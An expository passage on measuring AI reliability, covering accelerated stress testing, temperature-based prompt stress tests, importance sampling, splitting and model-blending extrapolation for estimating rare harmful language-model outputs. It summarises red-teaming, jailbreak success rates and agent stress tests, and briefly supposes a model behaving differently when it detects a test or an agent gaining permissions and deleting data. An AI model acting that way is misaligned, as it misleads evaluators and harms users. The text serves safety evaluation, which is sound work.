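*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) says that software "usually does not age", but some programs do deteriorate. A program with a memory leak fails to release some of the memory it has used and eventually runs out. If a server leaks 10 kilobytes per request and has 16 gigabytes to spare, it will crash after about 1.6 million requests, which takes 18.5 days at one request per second. Testers who send 20 requests per second can produce the crash in 22 hours. They can convert the result to normal use by counting requests, as engineers count loads for a washing machine, provided that each request leaks the same amount at the faster pace.

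An AI system can also change as it runs if it stores notes from earlier tasks or updates itself, and its answers can become inconsistent over a long conversation. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a study by Li, Krishnan and Padman of how long a language model stays consistent under adversarial pressure from a user. In that study, abrupt shifts in meaning from one turn to the next sharply raised the risk of an inconsistent answer.

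The number of turns before the first inconsistent answer has a distribution, like the life of a motor. The study fits accelerated failure time models, in which each influence multiplies the time to failure, as heat does in the scale-accelerated model. It uses them to give early warnings during a conversation, not to predict the time to failure in normal use from a harsher test.

### Four ways to apply stress

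For AI systems that don't age, Hong and colleagues propose more use cycles, harder or corrupted inputs, unfamiliar operating environments and injected errors.

More use is the simplest stress to arrange. A self-driving car that covers 200 miles a day will probably fail sooner than one that covers 20, and developers can run a model on many computers at once. This is direct sampling, which means running the system under normal conditions of use and counting failures. It saves calendar time but doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed, just as running washing-machine motors continuously didn't reduce the number of motors needed.

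Harder inputs can make each rollout more likely to fail. Hong and colleagues suggest testing face recognition on identical twins, adding noise to the input, or using adversarial attacks, which are small input changes chosen to make the model give a wrong answer. In their example, added noise makes a classifier label a horse as a deer. Testers can also put the system in situations outside its training data, or corrupt its calculations to see whether the output is still correct.

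According to Hong and colleagues, the key step is to model the acceleration factor and so link the test results to normal use. They don't propose a model for it. Min, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, list similar kinds of stress, again without an acceleration factor, but they also summarise a failure model from which testers could derive one:

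λ = Σ λ_j p_j

In this model, λ is the failure rate, λ_j is the rate at which disturbances of type j occur, and p_j is the probability that one causes a failure. Suppose a car's camera encounters heavy rain ten times per 1,000 miles, with a 1% chance of failure each time, and an unfamiliar object once per 1,000 miles, with a 20% chance. The car then fails 0.3 times per 1,000 miles. If testers make heavy rain 100 times as frequent and remove the unfamiliar objects, they will see ten failures per 1,000 miles. Dividing by 100 gives 0.1, which is the correct rate for rain but omits the failures caused by unfamiliar objects, two-thirds of the total in use.

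The conversion also requires p_j to stay the same under stress, which may not be true if constant rain is worse for the camera than occasional rain. Testers can sometimes measure how well one setting stands in for another. Hong and colleagues cite a comparison of simulated driving with track tests, in which 62.5% of the unsafe simulated tests were also unsafe on the track and 93.3% of the safe ones were also safe. These figures don't show how often such scenarios occur on public roads.

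### Stress tests for agents

Pan and colleagues extend the proposals to agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. They add stresses such as content designed to trap the agent, corrupted memory, tools aimed at targets the agent has no permission to touch, and faults that make a component crash, omit a reply or return a wrong value. They cite experiments by Tan and colleagues, who injected faults into agents' network traffic and showed that reliability depends on both the model and the software around it.

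However, Pan and colleagues intend the tests to show how performance degrades and whether the system detects, contains and recovers from failures. They give no factor for converting the results into a failure rate in normal use.

In a laboratory example, Faddi and colleagues subjected an image classifier to adversarial attacks of different strengths. They counted wrong labels while repeatedly retraining the classifier, and its accuracy could fall and then recover. Such a test can show whether retraining helps, but the strength of an artificial attack has no known relation to the images the classifier would receive in use.

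An acceleration factor for agents would also be hard to check. Chipmakers can compare their predictions with failures in the field, but Pan and colleagues report that no repository yet records both agents' failures and how much customers used the agents. Self-driving cars are better documented because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report their results. From December 2017 to November 2019, four companies' cars left autonomous mode 479 times, at rates from 0.083 per 1,000 miles for Waymo to 0.593 for Zoox. With a similar record for agents, developers could check whether stress test results predict failures in use.

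### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies ideas from highly accelerated stress testing of electronics to language models. The method sends the same prompt to a model many times, treats each answer as an independent trial and estimates the failure probability from the share of answers that fail. The stress is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token.

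Sampling temperature resembles physical temperature mathematically. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the sampling temperature, and this has the same form as the Arrhenius relation. At a temperature near 0, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score. A token that is 1% as likely as the most likely token at a temperature of 1 is 0.01% as likely at 0.5. For a single token, testers can therefore convert probabilities exactly from one temperature to another. But a failure is usually a property of a whole answer, in which each token depends on those before it, and extra randomness can lead the model out of a bad answer as well as into one.

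Broadwater first calibrated the method on a small model, Gemma 3N E4B. Gemma failed on 5.5% of answers at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The main experiment compared Gemma with GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. Each model answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Another language model judged the answers, counting harmful content, incoherent text and answers without an explicit refusal as failures.

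At temperature 0, Gemma failed on 19.5% of answers and GPT-OSS on 7.8%. If only harmful answers count, the rates are 5.4% and 1.3%. Broadwater uses the broader rates to predict about 19,500 and 7,800 failures per 100,000 queries. This prediction applies only to queries like the 90 prompts, which come from a safety benchmark. For most products, these prompts are probably a much stronger stress than the temperature setting, and the experiment provides no factor for converting its failure rates to those in ordinary use.

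Broadwater also argues that conventional tests with few answers per prompt hide such differences. With three answers per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989 on a scale from 0 to 1, where an answer gets half a point if it lacks an explicit refusal and no points if it is harmful or incoherent. The label rates from 100 answers per prompt convert to about 0.88 and 0.92 on the same scale. Collecting more answers should make an average more precise without lowering it, and the sampling error on 270 answers is only about 0.016. Some difference other than the number of answers must therefore explain most of the gap, so the comparison is weak evidence for Broadwater's argument.

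Broadwater describes the assumption of independence as an approximation and warns that correlated answers would make the estimates look more certain than they are. Repeated answers to one prompt also provide little information about other prompts. If each prompt either always failed or never did, Gemma's 9,000 answers at temperature 0 would be only as informative as 90 independent ones, and the 95% margin of error on its failure rate would be about 8 percentage points instead of 0.8. When comparing temperatures, Broadwater accounts for this by resampling whole prompts to calculate the confidence intervals.

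The experiment measures the failure rate separately at each temperature and doesn't estimate a factor for converting the rate at a high temperature to the rate at a normal one. Broadwater uses "accelerated" to mean that the method gathers evidence faster. The results also suggest that a general conversion factor would be unsafe. In the calibration, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 made failures 1.4 times as frequent. In the main experiment, the rate barely changed between 0 and 0.8 for three of the models, and for GPT-OSS it fell from about 8% to about 3%. If a tester had run GPT-OSS only at 0.8 and assumed that a higher temperature is always harsher, they would have badly underestimated its failure rate at 0.

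This appears to be because different failures respond differently to temperature. At temperature 0, incoherent text accounts for 6.1 of GPT-OSS's 7.8 percentage points, so most of the fall must come from fewer incoherent answers. Harmful answers may have become more frequent, less frequent or stayed the same. A single acceleration factor can't describe both kinds of failure, just as it can't describe two failure mechanisms with different activation energies.

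### Whether testers must know why a model fails

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) argues that accelerated testing can't provide strong evidence of reliability for neural networks that analyse images. Accelerated testing requires testers to understand precisely why a product fails, and these networks probably have many failure mechanisms that interact in complex ways. Testing won't necessarily reveal these mechanisms either. If all the test photographs of animals are well lit, the model's failures on them won't show that it performs poorly in the dark.

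This is part of a broader argument that developers can rarely collect representative test images. If a sample contains n of the N possible images, the expected squared error in the model's estimated accuracy is

E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

where σ² is the variance of accuracy across all images. The correlation ρ measures whether images on which the model succeeds are more or less likely to enter the sample. When E[ρ²] is 0.01, a sample of half of all possible images is no more accurate than 100 images chosen at random. A stressed test is an extreme case, because testers deliberately choose inputs on which the model is likely to fail. They can correct for this by importance sampling, but only if they know how likely each chosen input is in the test and in use.

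The objection is weaker against direct sampling, because testers who count failures at use conditions don't need a theory of why they happen. They need representative inputs, and Goldman and Tsotsos accept that some organisations can collect them. For example, a hospital could test a model on every X-ray it took in a year, if its X-rays change little from year to year. A company that records the requests to its language model could similarly test the model on a sample of them.

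Testers can also use a known type of difficult input without fully understanding why it causes failures. Suppose a face-recognition gate confuses identical twins on 30% of attempts, and one attempt in 10,000 involves someone whose twin is in the database. Twins then add 0.003 percentage points to the gate's failure rate, however the network works internally. This figure is only a minimum for the total failure rate because it leaves out poor lighting and every other cause, so the objection still applies to estimates of the total.

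The strength of the evidence from injected errors depends on the type of error. Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that artificial faults are as hard to detect as real ones. This doubt applies least to soft errors from radiation, because testers can flip the same bits on purpose and engineers can measure how often radiation flips them. Multiplying the rate of flips by the share that cause a failure gives a failure rate. Nobody has measured how often an agent's memory is corrupted in the ways that testers invent.

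Stress testing is even harder when failures interact. Pan and colleagues describe a driving simulation in which researchers injected errors into the parts of a system that detect objects and locate the car. Models that treated these parts as independent fitted the results less well, because an error in one part could trigger errors in another. Testers therefore can't always measure each failure mechanism separately and multiply the reliabilities, as engineers do for independent failure modes in hardware.

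### Searching for failures

Stress can still help developers find out how a system fails, even if it can't tell them how often. One method is adaptive stress testing, in which an algorithm controls the simulated environment and learns from each attempt how to make the system fail. It looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances, a₁, a₂ and so on, by maximising

Π p(a_i), subject to the system failing

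where p(a_i) is the assumed likelihood of each disturbance.

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied the method to a simulated aircraft that a neural network steered along a taxiway using camera images. In 400 ordinary runs with random starting positions and four types of cloud cover, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. By the rule of three, 400 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below about 0.75% under those conditions.

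The algorithm then slightly changed the brightness of the image's pixels, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. It found no way to steer the aircraft off the taxiway with changes of up to 0.027 but succeeded at 0.028. At 0.035, it first turned the aircraft right and then sharply left, a failure the researchers describe as non-obvious. Random changes of the same size never moved the aircraft more than five metres from the centreline. In further simulations, the network was easiest to mislead when the aircraft crossed the gaps between the dashes of the centreline.

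The search therefore helped explain a failure, which partly answers Goldman and Tsotsos, but it didn't provide a failure rate. The likelihood is for one sequence of disturbances, and a failure rate would have to include every sequence that ends in failure. That likelihood also depends on an assumed distribution for the size of the brightness changes, not on measurements of real taxiways. Under that distribution, the most damaging pattern of a given size is as likely as any other pattern of that size, although random ones did no serious harm.

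Red-teaming applies a similar approach to language models. People or other AI systems search for prompts that make a model misbehave, adjusting their attempts based on what works. If a red team succeeds on five of 100 attempts, the 5% success rate depends on the team's skill and persistence as well as the model's weaknesses. A failed search is also hard to interpret, since a better team might have succeeded, or the model might have behaved differently because it detected the test.

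Both methods are closer in purpose to HALT, which looks for weaknesses to fix, than to a test that estimates a failure rate. The table compares the elements of a quantitative hardware test with their nearest AI counterparts:

| Element | In hardware | Nearest AI counterpart | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One motor or chip | One rollout | Copies of a model are identical, so repeated runs of one prompt say little about others |
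| Stress | Heat, voltage, humidity | Hard or corrupted inputs, unfamiliar environments, injected errors, sampling temperature | No common scale of severity, and a higher setting can reduce failures |
| Failure mechanism | Corrosion, fatigue | The reason a model fails on a type of input | Often unknown, and several reasons can interact |
| Life distribution | Weibull, with β from earlier failures | Constant failure probability per rollout, or number of requests or turns if the system changes as it runs | A fixed model has no wear-out that would let a longer test replace units |
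| Acceleration factor | Life in use divided by life under stress | Failure probability under stress divided by failure probability in use | No physical law predicts it, and it changes with the mix of inputs |

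## Reweighting stressed samples when both probabilities are known

Testers can sometimes calculate an acceleration factor for each outcome they observe from an AI system, even though no physical law gives one. They need to know how probable the outcome was in the stressed test and how probable it would have been in use. Statisticians call this method importance sampling and have long used it to estimate the probabilities of rare events in fields such as finance and manufacturing.

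Let y be an outcome, such as one complete answer from a language model, and let p(y) be its probability in use. Testers draw outcomes from a proposal instead, which is a distribution or model in which failures are common and y has probability q(y). After N draws, they estimate the failure probability in use, μ, as

(1/N) Σ F(y_i) × p(y_i)/q(y_i)

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 for any other outcome. The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the outcome's weight. If the proposal makes a particular failure 1,000 times as likely as it is in use, that failure counts as a thousandth of a failure.

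The weights cancel the effect of the stress. On average, a failure y makes up a share q(y) of the draws and contributes p(y)/q(y) each time it appears, so its average contribution per draw is q(y) × p(y)/q(y), or p(y). Summing over all failures gives μ for any proposal that can produce every failure that can occur in use. If q(y) is zero for one of these failures, it never enters the sum.

Hardware engineers can't reweight stressed samples this way, because nobody can calculate the probability that a chip that failed at 125°C would have gone through the same sequence of events at 55°C. Where the calculation is possible, testers don't need a theory of why the system fails, so reweighting avoids one of Goldman and Tsotsos's objections to accelerated testing.

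### A worked example

Suppose a model fails with probability μ = 1/10,000 on each run. If testers estimate μ from N direct runs, the relative standard error is √((1 − μ)/(μN)). Reducing this error to 10% takes about a million runs, of which about 100 will fail.

Now suppose that 20% of runs drawn from a proposal distribution fail, and that every failure has the same weight. Since the true failure probability is 0.0001, that weight must be 0.0001/0.2, or 1/2,000. The relative standard error after N runs is √((1 − 0.2)/(0.2N)), which is 10% for 400 runs. About 80 of those runs would fail, giving an estimate of (80 × 1/2,000)/400, or 1 in 10,000. If the 400 runs were sampled directly instead, there would probably be no failures.

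The weights are equal only if the proposal makes every failure more likely by the same factor. This never quite holds in practice, and large departures can ruin the estimate.

### Failures that the proposal rarely produces

Suppose half of the model's failure probability, or 1 in 20,000, comes from a second kind of failure that the proposal produces only once in a million runs. The proposal still produces the first kind on 20% of runs. A sample of 400 runs has only a 0.04% chance of including the second kind, so almost certainly about 80 runs fail as before, each with a weight of 1/4,000. The estimate is then 1 in 20,000, which is half the true value. Its apparent standard error is still 10%, because all the observed failures have the same weight.

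If a failure of the second kind occurs, its weight is 50 and the estimate jumps to about 12.5%, more than 1,000 times the true value. The formula is still correct on average, because these rare overestimates would balance the usual underestimates over a very large number of repeated tests, but testers normally run the test once.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two influences on precision:

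relative variance = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

r is the proposal's failure probability, and D measures how far its mix of failures differs from the mix in use. When weights are equal within each kind of failure, D is Σ(P_k²/Q_k) − 1, where P_k is kind k's share of failures in use and Q_k is its share under the proposal. In the first example, D was zero and the bracket was 4. The second kind of failure raises D to about 50,000 and the bracket to about 250,000. A 10% standard error would then take 25 million runs, 25 times as many as direct sampling.

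Testers can't rely on the test to reveal this problem, because the failures that make D large are the ones missing from the sample. Yang and colleagues monitor how unequal the observed weights are, but acknowledge this can't guarantee that the test covers failures nobody has observed. Hardware tests have the same weakness when heat speeds up one failure mechanism so much that units fail before another can appear.

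Testers can partly remedy this with defensive sampling, which draws a fixed share λ of the runs from the original system. No weight can then exceed 1/λ. If half the runs come from the original system, the largest possible weight is 2, so a single unusual failure can't inflate the estimate a thousandfold. However, a test of 400 runs would still have only about a 1% chance of including the second kind of failure, and testers would need about 117,000 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

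Direct runs also limit how much failure probability the proposal could be missing. If 300,000 direct runs contain no failure of an unfamiliar kind, testers can say with 95% confidence that such failures add less than about 1 in 100,000 to the total failure probability. To claim a total much lower than that, they need some other reason to believe that the proposal covers every important kind of failure.

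### Accelerated evaluation of vehicles

Researchers who test automated cars adopted importance sampling before those who test language models. In 2017, Zhao, Lam and colleagues simulated human drivers cutting in front of an automated car. They fitted a statistical model to recorded lane changes, altered it to make dangerous lane changes common, and reweighted the resulting crashes. They reported that 1,000 simulated miles exposed the car to as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles of ordinary driving.

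In 2021, Arief and colleagues warned that importance sampling can underestimate the failure probability of machine-learning-based systems without any visible sign. They proposed estimating an upper bound instead, which is safer when coverage is in doubt.

In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng and colleagues extended the approach to longer interactions with traffic. They used data from ordinary driving to train the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make a hostile manoeuvre. They then tested a real automated vehicle on physical tracks with simulated traffic around it, and reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than under natural conditions.

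These savings depend on a traffic model, which supplies p(y), the probability of each manoeuvre. If real drivers cut in at a dangerously short distance twice as often as the model assumes, every crash that follows such a manoeuvre gets half the weight it should. Simulating more miles doesn't correct this error. The error is also hard to rule out, because even a large set of driving records contains few of the most dangerous manoeuvres.

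### Reweighting a language model's answers

With a language model, testers can calculate p(y), the probability of an answer y to a given prompt, exactly by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens. If the proposal is an altered version of the same model, they can calculate q(y) in the same way.

The drawback is that small differences in token probabilities multiply over the length of an answer. Suppose the proposal makes every token of one harmful answer 10% more likely and leaves another harmful answer unchanged. If the answers are 50 tokens long, their weights differ by a factor of 117. At 500 tokens, the factor is about 5 × 10²⁰. The proposal therefore has to stay close to the original model while failing much more often. This is one reason to consider extrapolating from less safe models instead, although that requires assuming a relationship between the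 models.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first used direct sampling to show that testing one answer per prompt can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and used a judge model to classify the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always generated its most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, 74% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

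Angell and colleagues then drew 1,000 answers to each request from a less safe version of each model and reweighted them. The results generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct runs. They report that reweighting needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct runs, and that 500 can be enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. At that failure rate, testers using 500 direct runs would see no failures 95% of the time.

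The evidence is weaker for rarer failures. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 direct runs have a 37% chance of producing no harmful answer, and the comparison leaves out requests where this happened. The comparison is therefore a good check at rates of about 1 in 1,000 and above, but it provides little support for the much lower estimates that the method also produces. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to check by direct sampling.

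A result can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each. For Phi-4, one ordinary paraphrase of the request above raised the estimated probability from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015.

The judge's mistakes also affect the estimate. If the judge wrongly marks 1 in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, correct reweighting gives a failure probability of at least about 1 in 10,000, even for a model that never fails. At very low failure rates, testers need to read the answers that contribute most to the estimate.

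### Events as rare as one in a billion

Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful behaviour to build and tune their proposals, and these are hard to find if a failure occurs once in a billion runs. Yang and colleagues address this with Iterative Unalignment, which trains an altered copy of the model as the proposal. The training uses a signal that tends to rise as failures become more likely, so it can begin before any failure has occurred. For example, if an agent might gain extra permissions and then delete important data, the signal could be the probability that it issues a delete command.

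To check such low estimates, they mostly chose events whose true probability they could calculate another way. One such event is a particular token appearing somewhere in a short text. At each step, the model assigns this token a probability, even if it then picks another. The researchers could estimate the event's probability accurately, even if the token never appeared, by adding up the probabilities of a first appearance at each step and averaging over many texts. Counting occurrences directly would take about 100 billion runs to reach a 10% standard error for a one-in-a-billion event.

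The tests covered more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion. For token events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in 50-token texts from GPT-2, the method needed about 1,100 runs, compared with about 92 million for direct sampling. Including the computation used to train the proposal, it was still about 950 times as efficient. The paper reports average gains of over 800 times for its most verifiable events rarer than 1 in 10 million.

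These comparisons require much less accuracy than the worked example. An estimate only has to fall within a factor of ten of the truth in 95% of repeated tests. That may be enough to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a billion, but not to show that a model meets a limit it only just satisfies.

For more common events, training the proposal can take more computing than it saves. In one example, the words "the", "was" and "and" had to appear in that order within ten tokens, which happens in about 0.26% of texts. The method needed 96 runs instead of 1,156, but it used about 59 times as much computing once training is included. For a similar event with a probability of about 1 in 800,000, it reduced total computing by a factor of 35.

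The savings were also smaller when the three words could appear in any order, because the proposal had to cover more ways for the event to happen. A harmful answer can take many more forms than three words in different orders, and its true probability is much harder to verify. The results show that reweighting can work for one-in-a-billion events, but they don't yet show that it works for realistic failures of large models.

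### Reweighting inputs

Testers can also reweight the inputs and leave the model unchanged. The customer-service assistant in the last section fails on 1% of hostile requests and 1 in 100,000 ordinary ones. In use, 1 request in 1,000 is hostile. If testers make half of the requests hostile, each failure on a hostile request gets a weight of 0.002 and each failure on an ordinary request gets a weight of about 2. The weighted average failure rate is then 1 in 50,000, which matches the rate in use.

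This test produces 250 times as many failures as direct sampling, but its estimate is no more precise. Half of the assistant's failure probability comes from ordinary requests, and the test includes only half as many of those as direct sampling does. Testing on harder inputs reduces the number of runs needed only if those inputs account for nearly all of the failures in use.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found such concentration in arithmetic word problems. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. Estimating that failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% would take about ten million runs by direct sampling. They used nine problem templates, each with about 100,000 equally likely versions made by changing the names and numbers. To reduce random mistakes, they took a majority vote over several answers to each version.

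One value often accounted for most of a model's errors. In a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b-low, a model set to use little reasoning, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The researchers used the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the sampling towards values that led to failures. Zhao and colleagues had also used this method for lane changes. The researchers then took 10% to 50% of the draws from the original distribution to guard against large weights.

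The saving ranged from none to 156-fold. It was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a vote over 16 answers, on a template where most failures involved a single number. On the same template, the saving almost disappeared with a vote over four answers. The saving was also small on a template where the model's errors were more common (2.59%) and more evenly spread. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do no better than direct sampling when failures are widely spread.

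The method can distinguish models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, gpt-oss-20b-low failed on 0.0254% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 0.0614%, about 25 and 61 times the 0.001% that five-nines reliability allows. When a model made no errors on a template, the search had no failures to work from, so Kim and colleagues reported the standard upper limit on the failure rate for a test without failures. For a million votes at 99% confidence, that limit is 0.00053%, which would meet the five-nines standard. However, the votes were drawn repeatedly from a stored pool of answers, so they are weaker evidence than a million fresh ones.

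### Reaching a failure in stages

Splitting methods estimate a rare event by dividing the route to it into stages. If the system must pass through stages A₁, A₂ and so on before it fails, then

μ = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(failure given the last stage)

A one-in-a-million failure might consist of six stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10. In the ideal case, 1,000 runs per stage, or 6,000 in all, would give a standard error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18 million runs for the same precision. To achieve this reduction, testers need a score that measures how close an unfinished run is to failure, and a way to start new runs from the closest ones.

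Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply the idea to partly written answers. The method pauses the model at intervals and groups similar partial answers. It copies answers in sparse groups and removes some from crowded ones, then lets the original model continue. Each group's total weight stays the same, so if one partial answer with a weight of 0.01 becomes ten copies, each has a weight of 0.001. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that fail.

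The original model writes every token, so testers don't need to compare its probabilities with those of a proposal. The estimate is correct on average no matter how testers group the answers, but poor grouping can make it useless in practice. In one experiment, a small story-writing model produced a toxic continuation about once in 80,000 runs. With random grouping, 91% of the tests gave an estimate of zero. The best grouping, which used the model's internal state early on and a toxicity score later, was about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

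With that grouping, estimates from separate tests of 14,336 runs had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the probability being estimated. The reference value was also uncertain by about 28%, because it was based on roughly 13 toxic stories in about a million direct runs. In the same experiment, estimates from Angell and colleagues' method varied more than those from direct sampling would have. The 10- to 20-fold saving on harmful requests therefore doesn't apply to every kind of failure.

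Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of poor coverage. They set up each method to estimate the probability of highly toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold so that more stories counted as failures. Using the existing samples, the method of Angell and colleagues gave 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ for the broader event, 42% of the direct-sampling value. Weighted Ensemble came within 14% of that value with every grouping tested. The proposal had given an error of about 3% for the original event, so testers who relied on that result would have had no warning of the underestimate.

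*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses splitting for failures that depend on the input. Its method, GA-AMLS, estimates how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's most likely next one, at probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. It searches the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, rather than possible texts. At each stage it discards the activations furthest from producing the token, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly.

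The method keeps those variations realistic by using a fitted distribution of activations, so any error in the fit biases the result. In tests on models with one to four layers, it usually did better than the strongest alternative when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the alternative could do better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors checking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer the more cautious alternative.

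Both methods need a suitable score, which may not exist for a complicated failure. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the handmade score with one based on distances between a model's learned internal representations. In estimating how often a classifier misreads handwritten digits, its average error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of a traditional splitting method.

They also estimated the rate of successful jailbreaks when a known share of users are attackers. If that share was at least 1 in 1,000, the estimates' average error relative to reference values was 2.6%. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28% on average, so the comparison can't show that the estimates are accurate to within 2.6%.

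### What testers need for each method

Reweighting and splitting avoid an assumed acceleration law, but each method requires other information about the system or its use:

| Method | What testers need | When it can mislead or save little |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated driving evaluation | A simulator and the probability of each traffic manoeuvre | The traffic model is wrong about dangerous manoeuvres |
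| Angell and colleagues | Token probabilities from the model and the proposal, examples of failure and a judge | The proposal misses some kinds of failure, or the judge makes mistakes |
| Iterative Unalignment | Token probabilities, a copy of the model to train and a signal related to the failure | The signal favours only some routes to failure, or the event is too common to justify training |
| Kim and colleagues | A known distribution of inputs and a way to check answers | Failures are spread evenly over the inputs |
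| Weighted Ensemble | A failure score and the ability to continue partial answers | The grouping doesn't separate promising answers from the rest |
| GA-AMLS | A known distribution of inputs and access to activations | The fitted distribution of activations is inaccurate |
| SCARCE | Learned representations that separate failures from normal behaviour | The distances don't reflect how close a case is to failure |

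The company that built the model can meet these requirements more easily than an outside evaluator. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial model can still reweight inputs, as Kim and colleagues did with Gemini. Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, although they suggest a later version might need only token probabilities and the ability to write the start of an answer.

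Even a developer with full access to the model may not know how often users send each kind of request, and would have to estimate this from usage records. Kim and colleagues could calculate their weights because they chose how often each word problem appeared.

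## Extrapolating from a less safe model to the model under test

In an accelerated life test, engineers record failures at several high temperatures, fit a line to them and extrapolate to the normal operating temperature. Testers can do much the same with a language model if they have a less safe variant that often fails in the way they are worried about. They blend the two models in different proportions, measure the failure rate in blends where it is high, and extrapolate to the model under test. This is the closest AI counterpart to accelerated life testing, because it relies on an assumed relation between the amount of stress and the failure rate. Importance sampling does not need this assumption, only the probability of each answer.

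The stress is the setting of a dial, α, which stands at 0 for the model under test and at 1 for the less safe variant. At each step of an answer, the blend gives a possible next token u the probability p_α(u), where

log p_α(u) = (1 − α) log p₀(u) + α log p₁(u) − log Z_α

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the tested model and the variant give to the token, and Z_α is the constant that makes the blended probabilities add up to 1. The tester draws a token from the blend, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

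Each time the dial moves by the same amount, the odds between two tokens are multiplied by the same factor. Suppose a bad token is a million times less likely than the only alternative in the tested model, and the two are equally likely in the variant. Halfway along the dial, the bad token is 1,000 times less likely. The logarithm of the odds therefore follows an exact straight line as the dial moves, so if a failure consists of that one choice, testers could extrapolate its odds without error.

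As with sampling temperature, this exact rule does not carry over to whole answers, because an answer can fail in many different wordings. Researchers have found that the logarithm of the failure rate is still often close to a straight line over part of the dial's range, and the methods in this section depend on that finding.

### Learning from weaker systems

Learning about a reliable system from less reliable versions of it predates language-model testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand. The finished agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, but earlier versions from the same training fell much more often. The researchers used those falls to learn which starting postures were dangerous, then tested the finished agent on such postures. In the median case, they found a fall with 3,100 times fewer episodes than by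 random testing.

Uesato and colleagues call this figure an acceleration factor, but they obtained it by testing the finished agent both ways. To estimate its failure rate, they reweighted the results from dangerous postures, so if the weaker agents' failures misled them, they would mainly need more episodes. They still warn that the approach is insufficient if the weaker agents' failures are nothing like those of the agent under test.

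Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025, applied a dial of the kind described above to language models. In one test, harmful answers to a prompt rose from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. Across versions of the model trained on different data mixtures, the same setting made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common, so a setting has no fixed acceleration factor. Goodfire offered the method as a way to detect unwanted behaviour and said it does not measure how common the behaviour is, which makes it closer to HALT than to a quantitative life test.

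### Logit Path Extrapolation

Logit Path Extrapolation, introduced in May 2026, uses the dial to estimate failure rates. (Logits are the scores from which a model calculates its token probabilities.) For example, if 10% of answers fail at α = 0.6 and 1% fail at α = 0.4, each reduction of 0.2 in α divides the failure rate by ten, and extrapolating gives a rate of 1 in 10,000 at α = 0.

The tester starts near the model under test and moves towards the variant in steps of 0.05, with ten rollouts at each setting, until at least half of the answers fail. The tester then works back towards the tested model with more rollouts per setting (13 to 100 in the experiments) and stops at the first setting with no failures. To estimate the tested model's failure rate, the tester fits a straight line to the logarithms of the measured rates and extends it to α = 0. The fit leaves out rates above 50%, because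 failure rates level off as they approach 100%.

The developers tried the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, with 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. An answer counted as a failure if another language model judged that it complied with the request. They kept the requests that had produced no failures in 100 rollouts, then ran 100,000 direct rollouts per request to separate those that produced at least one failure from those that produced none. Logit Path Extrapolation separated the two groups as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer rollouts.

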